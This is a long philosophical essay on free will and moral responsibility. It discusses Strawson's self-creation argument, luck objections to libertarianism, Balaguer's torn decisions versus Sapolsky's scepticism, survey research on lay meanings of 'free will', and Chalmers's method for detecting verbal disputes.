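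Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make sense of the idea that it could be just to punish some people with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. A reader need not believe in heaven or hell to understand this definition, but it sets a very high standard. Someone might think that the willing clerk deserves a reprimand, though nothing like hell, and doubt that he must have created himself to deserve it.

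Strawson thinks his opponents have to reject step 2. Compatibilists do reject it, since they ask only for the absence of certain constraints. Many of them, he says, happily admit that this is not true responsibility in his sense. They add that true responsibility could not apply to anything real, and so is not worth discussing. He replies that true responsibility is what most people mean by moral responsibility.

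Strawson supports this by citing people who accept the requirement and believe they meet it. Kant wrote that man must make himself good or evil, and Jean-Paul Sartre that man is responsible for what he is. John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that people choose whether to be good or bad as they grow up. Strawson also reports that only two of the students he discussed the argument with over fifteen years rejected it, though students who hear an argument from its leading advocate may not judge it independently.

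Strawson concedes that ordinary thought also conflicts with the self-creation requirement, since people tend to feel that being aware of their options and having to choose is enough to make them responsible. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman draws on the debate about moral luck, which concerns whether things beyond a person's control can affect how much praise or blame she deserves. He argues that some parts of common sense support the requirement while others contradict it, and that this makes Strawson's argument unpersuasive. This is a fair objection if the requirement rests mainly on common sense, but Hartman's side must still explain how a person can deserve to suffer for acting on a character she did not choose.

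### Choices that look like luck

The best-known objection to the independence account is that a choice without determining causes would be a matter of luck. R. E. Hobart argued in 1934 that an undetermined act would be like having your legs suddenly carry you somewhere you did not want to go. Ayer argued that either my choice is an accident, in which case it is irrational to blame me, or it is not, in which case it presumably has a causal explanation and we are back with determinism.

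Widerker and Schnall write in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism* that the standard libertarian response is that the luck objection begs the question, because it treats every undetermined decision as random, which libertarians deny. Kane adds that libertarians have already given up one kind of control, the power to guarantee beforehand which choice one will make. The objector must therefore show that nothing worth calling control is left, not just that this power is missing.

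Strawson also discusses Kane's positive account. Sometimes a person struggles to choose between options that her character disposes her to consider, typically between her duty and something she would rather do. Kane thinks her effort of will may be partly indeterminate, so her existing character does not fully explain the outcome. On his account, she makes herself through such struggles, and can later be ultimately responsible for choices that come easily from the character she has formed. Kane seems to accept step 2 of Strawson's argument and to hold that indeterminism stops the regress.

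Strawson asks how indeterminism could make anyone more responsible. If someone improves her character through efforts that depend partly on chance and otherwise on the character she already had, she seems merely lucky. Suppose two clerks with exactly the same history, character and thoughts struggle equally hard against the same temptation, and only one steals. Nothing about either of them before the choice explains the difference, so it is hard to see why one should go to prison and the other should not. Kane can reply that each clerk made her own choice for her own reasons. This is true, but it could also be true in a deterministic world, and it does not explain how indeterminism makes either of them more responsible.

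Michael McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face the libertarian's problem too, and that their usual tools, such as the idea that a free agent responds to reasons, do not remove it. Most compatibilists hold that people can be free whether or not determinism is true, so they also have to explain how someone can control a choice that nothing guaranteed. Hobart avoided this problem by holding that free will requires determination, but on his view, whether we are free depends on what physicists find out.

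### Torn decisions

Balaguer answers the luck objection by limiting how much indeterminism he asks for. L-freedom, if we have it, belongs to "torn decisions", in which two or more options seem tied for best and the person chooses while still feeling torn. He thinks we make a few every day, such as whether to have chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Some are important, as when a deadline forces someone to decide about a job she would love in a city she hates. He thinks we should want the steps we take while daydreaming in a park, and decisions where one option seems clearly best, to be determined or close to it.

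According to Balaguer, such a decision would be wholly undetermined if, given the past, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at the moment of choice, each of the tied options had a roughly equal probability and nothing else significantly affected which one the person took. Earlier causes could still determine that she would choose now, that she would choose between chocolate and vanilla, and even that the chances were equal.

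Balaguer argues that if any torn decisions are like this, the people who make them are L-free. The conscious decision would settle whether she eats chocolate or vanilla, and nothing would have made her choose as she did. Someone might object that the outcome was settled by quantum events in her brain, over which she had no control. Balaguer replies that this would be right if the quantum events came first and then caused the decision. But a decision that is undetermined until the moment of choice has no such prior cause, so the quantum events must be parts of the decision itself. He compares this to a baseball breaking a window. We can say that the ball's impact broke the window or that the subatomic events making up the impact did, and the two explanations do not conflict.

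This is a good answer to Hobart, because nothing foreign to the person produces the action. It is less help with the two clerks. It hardly matters that nothing explains why she chose chocolate ice cream, since she would have been equally happy with vanilla. But if a clerk is torn between stealing and not stealing, the theft reveals no more about her than restraint would have, which makes it harder to see why she deserves blame for it.

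Balaguer also says that L-freedom is worth wanting because, without it, something we are unaware of would settle every torn decision. A person might reasonably dislike hidden advertising settling whether she takes a job, but it is less clear why she should prefer that nothing settle it.

Sapolsky responds in *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025). He accepts that a single pure torn decision would prove that free will exists, but maintains that none can occur in a biological organism. People once blamed schizophrenia on bad mothering and dyslexia on laziness, and scientists have since found biological causes for both. Sapolsky expects more such discoveries and thinks Balaguer's position amounts to calling our ignorance free will. He therefore asks defenders of free will to prove where it fits in.

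Sapolsky sometimes argues against a stronger view than Balaguer's. He describes a torn decision as free of prior influences, whereas Balaguer allows any number of influences as long as none of them decides between the tied options. The history of neuroscience makes it likelier that something usually decides between them, but it does not show that something always does. Balaguer agrees that unnoticed factors determine many torn decisions, and he thinks we have no good reason to believe or deny that some are undetermined. He and Sapolsky therefore disagree about whether the evidence has settled the question, and Sapolsky's claim needs more evidence than Balaguer's.

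### Indeterminism without swerves

Both sides of the luck debate often imagine a world that runs deterministically until a random event interrupts it. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, reject this picture. They take Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a particle never has an exact position and an exact momentum at once, not just that nobody can measure both. They argue that larger systems also lack exact states.

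The lack of exactness matters most in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this when he reran a weather simulation with its starting numbers cut to fewer decimal places. The second run followed the first for a while, then diverged completely. Simulations of three black holes have turned out to depend on differences smaller than the Planck length, which Potter and colleagues describe as the smallest possible division of space. If nature contains no such fine detail, they argue, the present state of a chaotic system does not fix its future. They think the same is true of brains. In their view, physics already leaves possibilities open, and we need to explain how an organism makes the one it wants happen.

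The physics is contested. Balaguer thinks it is an open question whether any quantum events are undetermined. In Bohmian mechanics, one interpretation of quantum mechanics, particles always have exact positions and move deterministically. Chaos alone makes a system unpredictable but not indeterministic, so the argument depends on the claim that the exact values do not exist.

Even if people who think freedom requires independence from earlier causes are right about physics, they need to show that the resulting choices are more than luck. Henry Potter's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), takes up this problem in a chapter written with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a version of the luck objection, saying he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden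 and eat a slug. Potter and Mitchell answer that if indeterminacy is everywhere, no particular random event causes the action. The laws of physics leave a range of possible outcomes, and the way an organism is organised narrows that range, much as software constrains the flow of electrons in a computer without breaking any physical law. Evolution could not have selected for such control if behaviour were simply random. This control tends towards a result but does not guarantee it.

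Against this, *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on the website Naturalism.org, points out that on Potter and Mitchell's own account organisms gain control by constraining indeterminism, so it is hard to see how indeterminism makes a choice more the agent's own. The commentary adds that the power to act against everything a person's character, desires and deliberation favour would separate her from her choice. Potter and Mitchell's computer example supports this criticism, because software would constrain electrons just as well if every electron obeyed strict laws. The example gives us a reason to believe that whole organisms control what they do, which a compatibilist can accept.

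The philosopher Philip Goff raises a different objection to Mitchell in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, arguing that if physics fixes the probability of each choice, it constrains us at least as much as determinism would. Mitchell could answer that low-level physics does not account for everything, and that the organisation of a living thing also affects how likely its actions are. But if that means organisms shift the probabilities physicists would calculate from the particles alone, it is a bold claim about physics that needs its own evidence.

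### Freedom from all influence

Balaguer agrees with Sapolsky that nobody is Sapolsky-free, and says that nobody worth listening to ever thought otherwise. He denies that this shows we lack free will. If free will were Sapolsky-freedom, a woman would contradict herself by saying that her mother's advice influenced her decision but that she made it of her own free will. She plainly would not, and most people questioned by Andrew Vonasch, Scott Danielson and Alfred Mele also thought that free will survives such influences. (Balaguer himself doesn't think much turns on this, because he regards the question of what free will is as one about words.)

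He also argues that Sapolsky-freedom is not worth wanting, because it would mean making decisions that are not influenced by one's own preferences and deliberations, or by what one has learned from parents, teachers and friends. He contrasts it with Hume-freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, without which life would be "a veritable hell". We obviously have Hume-freedom, and evidence about where our desires come from cannot show otherwise, because the definition doesn't mention their origin.

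Balaguer reconstructed the definition because he found only loose remarks in the book about what "free will" means. In a footnote to his reply, Sapolsky calls it too broad. He means only the events that affected how you became the person you are at that moment, not every event in the history of the universe. If you want chocolate ice cream and the shop is closed, the closure does not show that you lack free will.

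This correction does not make his account fit the ordinary phrase, because a mother's advice is among the things that make someone who she is. But it does clarify what he cares about. He agrees that people are often Hume-free and can choose chocolate when they want it, but he thinks this is the wrong place to look for the free will "with which our lives are judged". In his view, we were not free in becoming people who would want chocolate. This is close to Strawson's requirement that a responsible person be the ultimate source of what she is like.

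On this reading, Sapolsky can answer the charge that his kind of freedom is not worth wanting. A thief can think it unfair to suffer for preferences he never chose, even if he has no wish to decide without any preferences. But if Strawson's argument works, we can reach the conclusion without Sapolsky's evidence about hormones, genes and childhood. That evidence can only make the conclusion more vivid, or persuade people who accept the principle but think they are exceptions to it.

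Strawson and Balaguer disagree about whether it is a fault in a definition that nothing could satisfy it. Strawson thinks an impossible kind of responsibility is worth discussing because ordinary ideas of justice depend on it. Balaguer finds it uninteresting to learn that we lack something nobody believed in. Which of them is right depends on what people assume when they blame and punish. If someone wants a criminal to suffer because she thinks he made himself wicked, it is worth telling her that nobody does. But if she never thought so, she learns little from this about whether her attitude is justified.

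### Influence and determination

Mitchell raises a different objection to Sapolsky in *Undetermined* (2025), saying that freedom from all prior causes is incoherent because a living thing just is something that carries causes forward through time. But prior causes can contribute to a decision and still leave the person a decision to make. Sapolsky cites much statistical evidence that evolution, genes, life in the womb and past experience affect behaviour. Mitchell says that nobody disputes this, but that it does not follow that these factors together fix everything a person does.

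Mitchell compares a person making a decision to a judge passing sentence. A country's constitution, laws and legal precedents guide the judge, but no "Justice Algorithm" could use them to produce the right sentence in every case, because the relevance of each consideration depends on all the others. Similarly, nobody could set in advance how much weight a brain should give every factor in every situation, since the possible combinations are effectively endless. People have to work out the weights as they go, and Mitchell thinks this is what deciding is.

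Sapolsky replies that brains do not need a stored response for every situation, because they sort situations into categories. We learn not to shove frail old people, unless something like a runaway vehicle is coming at them. Sea slugs and chimpanzees cope with endless possibilities in the same way. He adds that we did not choose our categories. As an example, he imagines a police officer with an unconscious bias against leprechauns, whose eyes go to leprechaun faces when he scans a crowd for a criminal.

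The reply explains how a brain without free will could cope with new situations, but it does not establish that only one outcome was possible. Mitchell's analogy does not establish that several were possible either, since a deterministic process can also reach a result that nobody could have listed in advance. To argue that more than one outcome is possible, Mitchell relies on evidence that the brain's components are noisy. Sapolsky accepts that any moment contains many possible futures, partly because complicated systems are unpredictable, but he insists that what we are is entirely a function of biology and environment. If chance also plays a role, that second claim needs qualifying, although chance would not give the person any more control over the outcome.

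Mitchell also argues that the sceptic reasons in a circle by claiming that we have no free will at any moment because we had none at any earlier moment. He thinks we do have some say in what we become. Children learn self-control from others, and as they mature they can take charge of the process, think about what motives they ought to have, and practise acting on them. Sapolsky answers that it would be just as circular to say that we choose freely now because we earlier chose to become people who would choose this way.

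Sapolsky also asks where the capacity for self-improvement comes from. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologist George Ainslie, pigeons could peck a lever for a small reward or hold back for a larger one, and 95 per cent of them pecked. When a second lever let them disable the first and so commit to waiting, only 30 per cent used it. Sapolsky compares the pigeons to recovering alcoholics, some of whom know they can safely drink soda water in a bar, while others know they must avoid the whole street. Some people manage their weaknesses well and others don't, and he attributes the difference to circumstances that none of them controlled.

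The sceptic's argument need not be circular, because it can start from infancy, when everyone agrees that we have no control over what we are like. It then needs the premise that responsibility cannot grow out of a condition in which there was none. Mitchell can point out that other abilities do grow in this way, since adults can talk although they could not as babies. Strawson could accept that self-control develops as speech does, but he would say that a woman can speak fluently without being responsible for having learned to, whereas she cannot deserve punishment for what she does unless she is responsible for what she is like. This is step 2 of his argument, and the growth of self-control does not settle whether it is true.

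## What ordinary speakers mean by "free will"

Compatibilists and their opponents accuse each other of changing the meaning of "free will". Ayer claimed to use "free" in its ordinary sense. The opposite claim appears in a post by Brian Earp on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, where "free" means free from causation and the ordinary notion is "laden with the concept of a soul". If both sides are making claims about what English speakers mean, the obvious way to test those claims is to ask English speakers.

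Ordinary speakers' answers can at least shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues, quoted in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono 2024), think that a theory of freedom may conflict with common judgements and still be true, but that its defenders must then explain why those judgements are mistaken.

### Weak influences and a compliance drug

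*What Does “Free Will” Mean?* (Vonasch, Danielson and Mele, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people share Sapolsky's definition of free will. The researchers recruited 200 Americans on Prolific and dropped three who failed an attention check. The remaining 197 read five scenarios in random order and rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that the people described had free will.

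In the first scenario, people choose which films to watch but do not completely control their taste in films. The second concerns a gene that makes its carriers 5 per cent more likely to graduate from college. The third concerns neurons that people need to see colours but do not directly control. In the fourth, people who saw an advertisement for Hawaii were 3 per cent more likely to have booked a holiday there a year later. The fifth is a control, in which scientists working for a secret military organisation have a drug that irresistibly causes people to decide whatever the scientists suggest through a brain chip. They give it to John Jones, a very honest man, and when he sees a stranger drop a $20 bill, they suggest that he keep it. He thinks about returning it, but decides to keep it.

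| Scenario | Agreed that there was free will | Neither | Disagreed | Mean (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste in films | 92.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 6.03 |
| Gene | 79.2% | 11.7% | 9.1% | 5.64 |
| Neurons | 73.1% | 10.7% | 16.2% | 5.31 |
| Advertisement | 87.3% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 5.80 |
| Compliance drug | 17.8% | 5.6% | 76.6% | 2.57 |

The drug case shows that the participants would not credit everybody with free will regardless of circumstances. The other four cases are good evidence that most American English speakers do not use "free will" to mean freedom from all influence.

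They are not evidence about determinism. An advertisement that makes people 3 per cent more likely to go to Hawaii leaves nearly everything about the decision open, and a libertarian like Balaguer would happily agree that they booked of their own free will. The neuron scenario isn't about a decision at all. Only the drug settles what somebody decides, but the drug case also contains manipulative scientists, a brain implant and the word "forced". Participants who think a free choice must be undetermined and participants who think it must be unmanipulated would both deny that John had free will, so their answers do not tell us which they think. (Pereboom's first story about Professor Plum has the same mixture of ingredients.)

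Sapolsky objects to relying on intuitions at all. He points out that people's views on pushing an innocent person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others depend on whether a human or a robot does the pushing, and that views on slavery differ between the seventeenth century and the twenty-first. He adds that his own lay intuitions probably do not help him understand why a carburettor, an economy or someone's spirit is "broken".

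These are good reasons not to settle moral or scientific questions by survey, but Vonasch and colleagues were asking what a phrase means. Most English speakers in the seventeenth century could have been wrong about whether slavery was permissible, but it is much harder to see how they could have been wrong about what the word "slavery" meant. A mechanic knows better than the rest of us why a carburettor is broken, but he does not get to decide that "broken" means "less than perfect".

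Sapolsky also finds it fascinating that 8 to 21 per cent of participants did not perceive free will in the first four scenarios. His range leaves out the neuron case, where the figure was 27 per cent, and it counts people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Between 5 and 16 per cent actually disagreed. They may share his definition, or some of them may have been puzzled by a question about seeing colours. Either way, a minority of this size suggests that people use the phrase in more than one sense, not that his is the usual one.

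### Definitions in people's own words

Researchers can avoid suggesting answers by asking people to define free will themselves. Monroe and Malle (2010), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked 180 undergraduates to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Lam and Yeung's *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (2025) reports that 65 per cent mentioned choice, 33 per cent doing what one desires, and 29 per cent the absence of internal or external constraints. Mele, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, adds that nobody mentioned a soul. Monroe and Malle also presented 175 students with neuroscientists' claim that free will is an illusion. About three quarters were unconvinced, and their most common reply was that people can make choices.

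Later studies had similar results. When Monroe and Malle interviewed 39 members of the public, 74 per cent mentioned freedom from constraints. *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being* sorted definitions in the same way and found that 64 per cent mentioned choice, 50 per cent doing what you want, and 69 per cent acting without constraints, while none mentioned indeterminism.

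Lam and Yeung systematically reviewed 18 articles covering 36 studies and 10,176 participants. They concluded that most people understand free will as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, uncoerced and reasonably free from constraints. They found the evidence about souls, consciousness and determinism inconclusive. They acknowledge that 29 of the 33 studies whose participants' country they could establish drew on Americans, and that about a third of the studies used only undergraduates. Lam also selected the studies alone. More importantly for philosophers, the review leaves out experimental philosophy, where most of the work on determinism has been done.

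Definitions like these don't show that the participants accept the constraint account, even though they sound like it, because people asked for a few lines don't list everything they take for granted. Bramhall and Hobbes could both have said that free will is the ability to choose. They disagreed about whether someone whose choice was already settled really had that ability, and none of these participants was asked about that.

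### Souls and the ability to do otherwise

The results change when researchers offer people statements to agree or disagree with. In *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019) surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore using the Free Will Inventory, a questionnaire of 29 statements. Both samples matched the population by sex and approximately by age. Most respondents believed in free will (82 per cent in the United States, 85 per cent in Singapore) and in dualism, the view that the mind or soul is not physical (76 and 88 per cent). Fewer believed in determinism (31 and 59 per cent).

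One of the statements defines free will as the ability to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice, including one's own desires and beliefs, were the same. 77 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Singaporeans accepted this libertarian definition. Another statement, close to the constraint account, is that people have free will as long as they can do what they want without others coercing or constraining them. Only about a quarter of the Americans agreed with it, compared with about half of the Singaporeans.

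This is the best survey evidence that the mild version of the independence account has some claim to be what people mean. But the same participants gave other answers that do not fit libertarianism. Those who believed more strongly in free will were slightly more likely to believe in determinism, and this link was stronger in Singapore. Of the people who accepted a compatibilist definition, 86 per cent of Americans and 92 per cent of Singaporeans also accepted an incompatibilist one. Wisniewski and colleagues regard this as a contradiction. It may not always be one, since someone could think that free will involves both acting on one's desires and being able to do otherwise, and so accept each definition as true but incomplete.

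The low American score for the constraint statement may have a similar explanation. Someone might deny that free will depends on not being coerced because they think a clerk threatened with a gun still has free will, since she could have refused. Lam and Yeung note that existing studies do not distinguish between lacking free will and being unable to exercise it. The Inventory's measure of belief in free will includes the statement that people have it even when external circumstances completely limit their choices. Ayer would have rejected that statement, but a firm believer in inner freedom might accept it.

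Solum and Stephenson (2026) make the related criticism, in *Measuring beliefs about free will*, that the first part of the Inventory measures how strongly people believe in free will, not what they take it to be, so a compatibilist and an incompatibilist could agree with the same statements but understand them differently. The 82 per cent of Americans who believe in free will therefore may not all mean the same thing by it.

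Wording seems to matter most in questions about souls. In Wisniewski and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent of Americans agreed that people would lack free will if it turned out they had no non-physical souls. Yet Mele reports that when Nahmias presented the statement that humans have free will only because they have non-physical souls, only 15 to 25 per cent agreed. The samples differed, but the two statements are so close in meaning that it is hard to treat either figure as a measure of what people believe. This contrast is much better evidence than Sapolsky's trolley example for his complaint that intuitions shift with wording.

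Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2018), in *Ordinary people think free will is a lack of constraint*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. In their experiments, people rated a person's free will as high unless something impaired her ability to make choices or act on them. Being held at gunpoint or drugged lowered the ratings. A minority also thought that a person without a soul would have less free will, but only because they thought he would be less able to make conscious choices. For these people, a soul seems to be part of their theory of how choosing works rather than part of what they mean by "free will".

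### Stories about determinism

To find out whether people think free will can exist in a deterministic world, experimental philosophers describe such a world and ask about someone who lives in it. Nahmias and his colleagues (2005) described a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born to deduce that he will rob a bank at a particular time, which he does. Inarimori and colleagues report that 83 per cent of participants thought Jeremy blameworthy, and most thought he acted of his own free will. These results seem to support compatibilism.

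Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) got a different result. They described a universe in which past events completely cause everything that happens, so that a man who chose French fries for lunch had to choose them. When they asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. But when they told other participants about Bill, who lives there and burns his house down to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, 72 per cent said that he was fully responsible.

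Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill distorts people's judgement. But a later meta-analysis found that emotional reactions have only a small effect, and people whose dementia blunts their emotions still held the agents in concrete stories responsible. People may simply think differently about particular wrongdoers than about responsibility in general. The contrast also appears across countries. Most participants in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia gave incompatibilist answers to the abstract question, while *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) used a concrete story in 20 countries and found people generally willing to blame and punish.

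All of these results assume that the participants understood the stories. Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, doubt it. They gave 556 people one of seven standard descriptions of determinism and looked for three mistakes:

- **Bypassing** is the belief that a person's own wishes and decisions make no difference to what he does. 69 per cent made this mistake.
- **Fatalism** is the belief that he would end up doing the same thing whatever he tried to do. 82 per cent made it.
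- **Intrusion** is the belief that he might still have chosen differently with the past and the laws of nature exactly the same, which determinism rules out. 55 per cent made it.

A third of the participants made all three mistakes, and only 16 people, under 3 per cent, made none. Ratings of free will varied with the mistakes people made. Among those who did not make the intrusion mistake of reading indeterminism into the story, the average rating was 2.69 out of 7 for people who thought Jeremy's choices were bypassed and 4.16 for people who did not. Those who made the intrusion mistake gave ratings of about 5.3, whether or not they also made the bypassing mistake.

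The figure of 3 per cent is probably too low. One of the statements used to detect bypassing is that it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank. An incompatibilist who understands determinism might agree with that because she thinks the distant past settled it. Murray and colleagues reply that in an earlier study, people's answers to this statement closely tracked their answers to a plainer one, that what Jeremy wants and believes has no effect on what he does. But *Freedom From What?* (Simmons, Rehren and colleagues, 2022) asked directly about desires and decisions, and found that people who thought determinism excludes freedom generally did not deny that desires and decisions cause actions. The phrase "no matter what" is also loose, and some participants may have taken it to mean only "definitely".

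The intrusion mistake is harder to explain away, and it is a problem for compatibilists. Inarimori and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants estimated the chance that the person in the story would do something other than what was bound to happen. In the concrete versions, 79 per cent of participants gave compatibilist answers, but only 27 per cent both gave such answers and put that chance at zero. About two thirds of the apparent compatibilists were therefore not judging a deterministic world. The participants in Murray and colleagues' study who avoided both intrusion and bypassing support neither side, since their average of 4.16 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

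Simmons and colleagues propose that the two camps are thinking about different freedoms. Their results suggest that people who say someone in a determined world is free are thinking about constraint, while those who say he is not are thinking about determination. When the latter group considered versions of the story in which the act was not determined, they too seemed to think about constraint. If so, the same person can switch between the constraint and independence accounts within a single questionnaire. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, suggest that people may also switch meanings in conversation, using "free will" in casual talk for doing what they want without external constraint, and in more intellectual talk for acting without any cause. They recommend that philosophers test this hypothesis by listening to people's conversations.

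Ordinary speakers also distinguish things that philosophers tend to treat as one. *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will* (Gavenas, Hieronymi and Maoz, 2022) found that people attribute more free will to easy decisions, where one option is clearly better, than to hard ones, where none is. Yet they think a person facing an easy decision is less able to decide otherwise. Together these findings pose a problem for the view that "free will" ordinarily means the ability to do otherwise. The first is also nearly the reverse of Balaguer's view, which locates libertarian freedom in torn decisions. *Responsibility Without Freedom?* (Vierkant et al., 2019) describes an earlier study in which people judged actions to be freer when nobody had deliberated about them, which poses a problem for compatibilists who connect freedom with responding to reasons.

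### Other languages

Almost all this evidence concerns an English phrase. In *The weirdness of belief in free will*, Berniūnas and colleagues (2021) compared "free will" with its dictionary equivalents in Lithuanian, Hindi, Chinese and Mongolian, and concluded that only the Lithuanian expression refers to the same concept. They also found that 91 per cent of participants in studies of belief in free will came from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. They concluded that belief in free will is not psychologically universal.

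Wisniewski and colleagues' Singapore sample does not answer this, because everyone there took the questionnaire in English. The finding also does not mean that Hindi speakers would treat the threatened clerk and the willing clerk alike. Hannikainen and colleagues could ask about blame and punishment in 20 countries, and a language can have words for threats, choices and fault without having one phrase that means the same as "free will". But the finding does count against defending a definition by saying that it captures what human beings have always meant.

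### What a survey can settle

Vonasch and colleagues think that anyone who wants to refute free will must first show that his definition captures the common meaning. This is a fair criticism of Sapolsky's headline claim that there is no free will. His eccentric definition misleads a reader who takes the claim to mean that she did not choose her holiday. He could avoid the problem by claiming instead that nobody is responsible for having become the person they are, and his evidence about genes and hormones would be just as strong or weak as before.

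Usage is less helpful in choosing between the constraint account and the milder version of the independence account. People's own definitions favour the first, the libertarian statement in the Inventory favours the second, and responses to the stories about determinism are split. Better experiments might produce a clearer answer, for instance by teaching participants what determinism is before asking about it. If nearly everyone who understood the question then said that the willing clerk stole of his own free will, we would know that Ayer was using the phrase correctly. We would still not know whether the clerk deserves prison, because the public might be wrong about whether this kind of freedom is enough for desert, and Sapolsky's reminder about slavery is relevant here. And if people turned out to mean a power to choose differently with the whole past held fixed, we would still need physics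 and neuroscience to find out whether anybody has it.

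## How to test whether a dispute is only about a word

Two people arguing about free will can test whether they disagree only about the phrase by agreeing not to use it and seeing what they still disagree about. They don't need a survey of what the phrase means. But people can misread the result, and a result for one pair may not hold for another.

### What makes a dispute verbal

The standard example of a verbal dispute comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to the trunk of a tree. A man walks round the tree, but the squirrel moves round the trunk just as fast, so that it always faces him with the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James said that this depends on what "going round" means. The man does go round the squirrel in the sense that he is first to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not in the sense that he gets beside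 it or behind it. James thought that this distinction would leave people nothing to dispute.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that a dispute can be verbal even when both sides mean the same thing by a word and one of them is wrong. Suppose two people are arguing over "go round", both intend to use it however English speakers generally do, and English speakers use it in only one way. Then one of the two is wrong, but their argument is as pointless as it would be if they meant different things.

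A dispute can be only about a word even if neither party can define the word. In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, the narrator Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, but he grants the biologist Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood. The two need not disagree about whales at all, even if neither can say exactly what he means by "fish".

On Chalmers's broader definition, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. If a disagreement about something else also contributes, the dispute is partly verbal. Agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

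The definition applies to particular disputants, not to questions. Two people might disagree about whether "the man went round the squirrel" is true. If they agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, their dispute is verbal. If they agree that he went round some animal, but one of them thinks it was a mouse, their dispute is factual. Similarly, the question "is free will compatible with determinism?" is neither verbal nor substantive in itself. Hume's claim that the whole controversy had turned merely on words was about all the disputants, so one would have to check it pair by pair.

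Joshua May (2014), in *On the Very Concept of Free Will*, finds it implausible that the problem of free will is a verbal dispute. He thinks the suggestion is uncharitable, because philosophers are unlikely to have made such a simple mistake. He also thinks we should assume a word has one meaning unless we have evidence that it has two, and that the prospect of getting rid of a philosophical problem is not evidence. These are good objections to the claim that "free will" is ambiguous. But on Chalmers's definition, two people can have a verbal dispute about a word with a single meaning if one of them is mistaken about that meaning. Chalmers thinks verbal disputes beset the literature on free will, but he adds that the debate has substantive elements too.

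May proposes instead that two factors, which he calls liberty and ensurance, guide our use of "free will". Liberty is having at least two genuine options. Ensurance is having one's action depend in the right way on one's state of mind and surroundings. We call people free when they seem to have both and unfree when they seem to have neither, and May reports that surveys of non-specialists fit this pattern. If only one factor is present, the concept may not settle whether the person is free.

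An incompatibilist would say that the willing clerk is such a case, because he acts on his own wishes but has only one possible future. May thinks that philosophers who disagree about cases like this are not talking past each other. But if two of them agreed that the clerk had ensurance and lacked liberty, and agreed about what he deserved, they would seem to have nothing left to argue about except whether to call him "free".

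### The method of elimination

One way to expose a verbal dispute is to ask each side for a definition. This often fails, because people can use a word competently without being able to define it. Chalmers therefore recommends the method of elimination, which works as follows:

1. Bar the disputed word, together with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Using only the remaining words, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
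3. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, bar that as well and look again.
4. If a real disagreement remains, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If none remains, the original dispute was verbal, unless the parties have run out of words in which to state it.

Suppose two people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is not just about a word. But if two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they will probably find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can think of.

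Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the other. Chalmers adds that it must not do so only by settling how to use a word. For example, the astronomers might disagree about whether scientists should use words in whatever way is most useful to science. Settling this might settle what they say about Pluto, but only by settling how to use the word "planet", so their disagreement about words does not show that they disagreed about Pluto.

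We can try the method on Ayer and a free-will sceptic who disagree about whether the willing clerk acted freely. They must argue without the words "free", "freely" and "free will". They agree about whether anyone threatened the clerk and whether he would have left the money in the drawer if he had decided to. If they disagree about whether he deserves to suffer for taking it, and this is why they disagreed about whether he acted freely, their dispute was not merely verbal.

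This test works even if each side began by defining "free" differently. Ayer might have said that acting freely is acting without constraint, and the sceptic that it is acting independently of the past. Both may still mean by "free" whatever control a person needs to deserve blame, and have different theories of what that control is. We can find out whether they do by asking them about blame without using the word, but not from their definitions alone.

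When people give rival answers to a question like "what is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions of it. For example, one person might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. We call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂, and stop using "freedom" without a number. The two people may still disagree about whether freedom₂ is necessary for moral responsibility, or whether freedom₁ is what we truly value. But if they agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and provides a weak sort of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable if we had it, they were probably disagreeing only about a word.

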